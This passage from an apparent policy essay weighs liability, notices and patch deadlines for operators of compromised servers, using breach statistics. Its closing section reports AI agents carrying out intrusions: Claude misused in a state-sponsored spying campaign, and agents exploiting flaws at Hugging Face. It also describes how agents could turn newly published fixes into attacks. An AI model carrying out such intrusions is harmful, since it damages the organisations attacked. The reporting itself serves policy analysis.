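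Somebody has to pay for quarantine, and Çetin and colleagues expect it to be hard to expand because internet providers have little reason to offer it. The provider in their Mirai study didn't quarantine customers of its cheaper brand or its business customers. Liability could help even if it doesn't make tenants more careful, because the notice rule would give providers a reason to build a quarantine system and staff it at weekends.

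Notices are cheap and worth keeping, but the trials suggest that they work best when they reach the right person and concern something specific. Researchers have largely not tested whether notices would work better if they were backed by liability. The emails in the spam trial carried no threat of a lawsuit.

Direct regulation sets requirements for operators before any harm occurs. Since 2021, a directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has required federal civilian agencies to fix listed flaws that attackers are known to be using, often within two weeks. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security from outside, found in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that these agencies were about 1.6 times as likely as other organisations to meet the deadlines. The agencies may already have been better prepared, but the comparison suggests that a specific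 deadline can be effective even without liability for damages.

Rules can also produce compliance without much security. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that spending on security before a breach was associated with fewer failures at American healthcare organisations, but that the benefit was smaller when outside requirements had forced the spending. Liability has an advantage in principle, because it lets operators choose the precautions that suit their own systems, but a small firm may not know enough to choose well. For the accounting firm, "install critical fixes within 14 days" is probably more helpful than "take reasonable care".

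### How intruders get in

Pressure on operators can reduce harm only if they can stop the break-ins. In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, intruders began 22 per cent of breaches with stolen or guessed credentials and 20 per cent by exploiting a software flaw. *M-Trends 2025*, from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, found that 33 per cent of intrusions began with a software flaw and 16 per cent with stolen credentials, counting only cases where Mandiant could identify how the intruder got in.

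The two methods together account for 42 per cent of Verizon's breaches and 49 per cent of Mandiant's. The companies draw on different cases, and Mandiant's customers probably face more skilled attackers than the average small business. Neither set of cases is a sample of hijacked computers. An intruder who only relays traffic through a small server may never appear in them, because nobody investigates.

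Ordinary care would stop many of the intrusions that begin with a stolen password. In *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, Meyer and colleagues (2023) studied Microsoft business accounts and estimated that asking for a second proof of identity cut the risk of compromise by more than 99 per cent, and by 98.56 per cent even when the password had leaked. The researchers studied their own employer's product, but even a much smaller benefit would justify such a cheap precaution.

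Software flaws are a harder case because the figures combine flaws that had a fix with flaws that did not. Mandiant examined 138 flaws that were disclosed in 2023 and exploited by attackers, who had used 97 of them (70 per cent) before a fix was available. Attackers often go on using a flaw for months after the fix comes out, and those later victims could have avoided the attack, so the 70 per cent figure does not measure the share of victims who were blameless.

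Many operators are slow to make even urgent repairs. Verizon studied flaws that attackers were known to have exploited in devices at the edge of a network, such as the equipment that lets staff connect from home. Organisations completely fixed only about 54 per cent of these flaws during the year, taking a median of 32 days. Mandiant found that when attackers first exploited a flaw after its fix came out, they took an average of five days in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. A rule that rewarded operators for patching within a month would therefore leave much of the danger in place.

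### Whether AI attackers change the picture

The delay began shrinking before AI agents could carry out attacks by themselves, so AI can't explain most of the decrease. Agents could shorten the delay further by reading a newly published fix, working out which flaw it repairs, and attacking servers that haven't installed it yet.

So far, the reported cases mostly involve familiar methods. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign in which a group that it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude to target about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and said that it relied mainly on standard, openly available hacking tools. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 used similarly basic techniques. But at Hugging Face the agents exploited flaws in dataset software that the company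 had written itself, so it had no outside fix to install.

These cases are a poor basis for estimating a percentage. Several began as tests in which the agents were told to hack something, and the developers could report only the intrusions they found. Intrusions that used an unknown flaw and left few traces are the most likely to be missing. There appears to be no published count of intrusions by AI agents that records how each one began.

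Ordinary care could become more valuable even if AI attackers use more unknown flaws. Suppose there are 100 intrusions a year, and basic precautions would stop 60 of them. If AI doubles those 60 to 120 and quadruples the other 40 to 160, the share that basic precautions would stop falls from 60 to 43 per cent, but the number they would stop doubles. The number of intrusions for which the weak-security rule gives victims no one to sue would quadruple.
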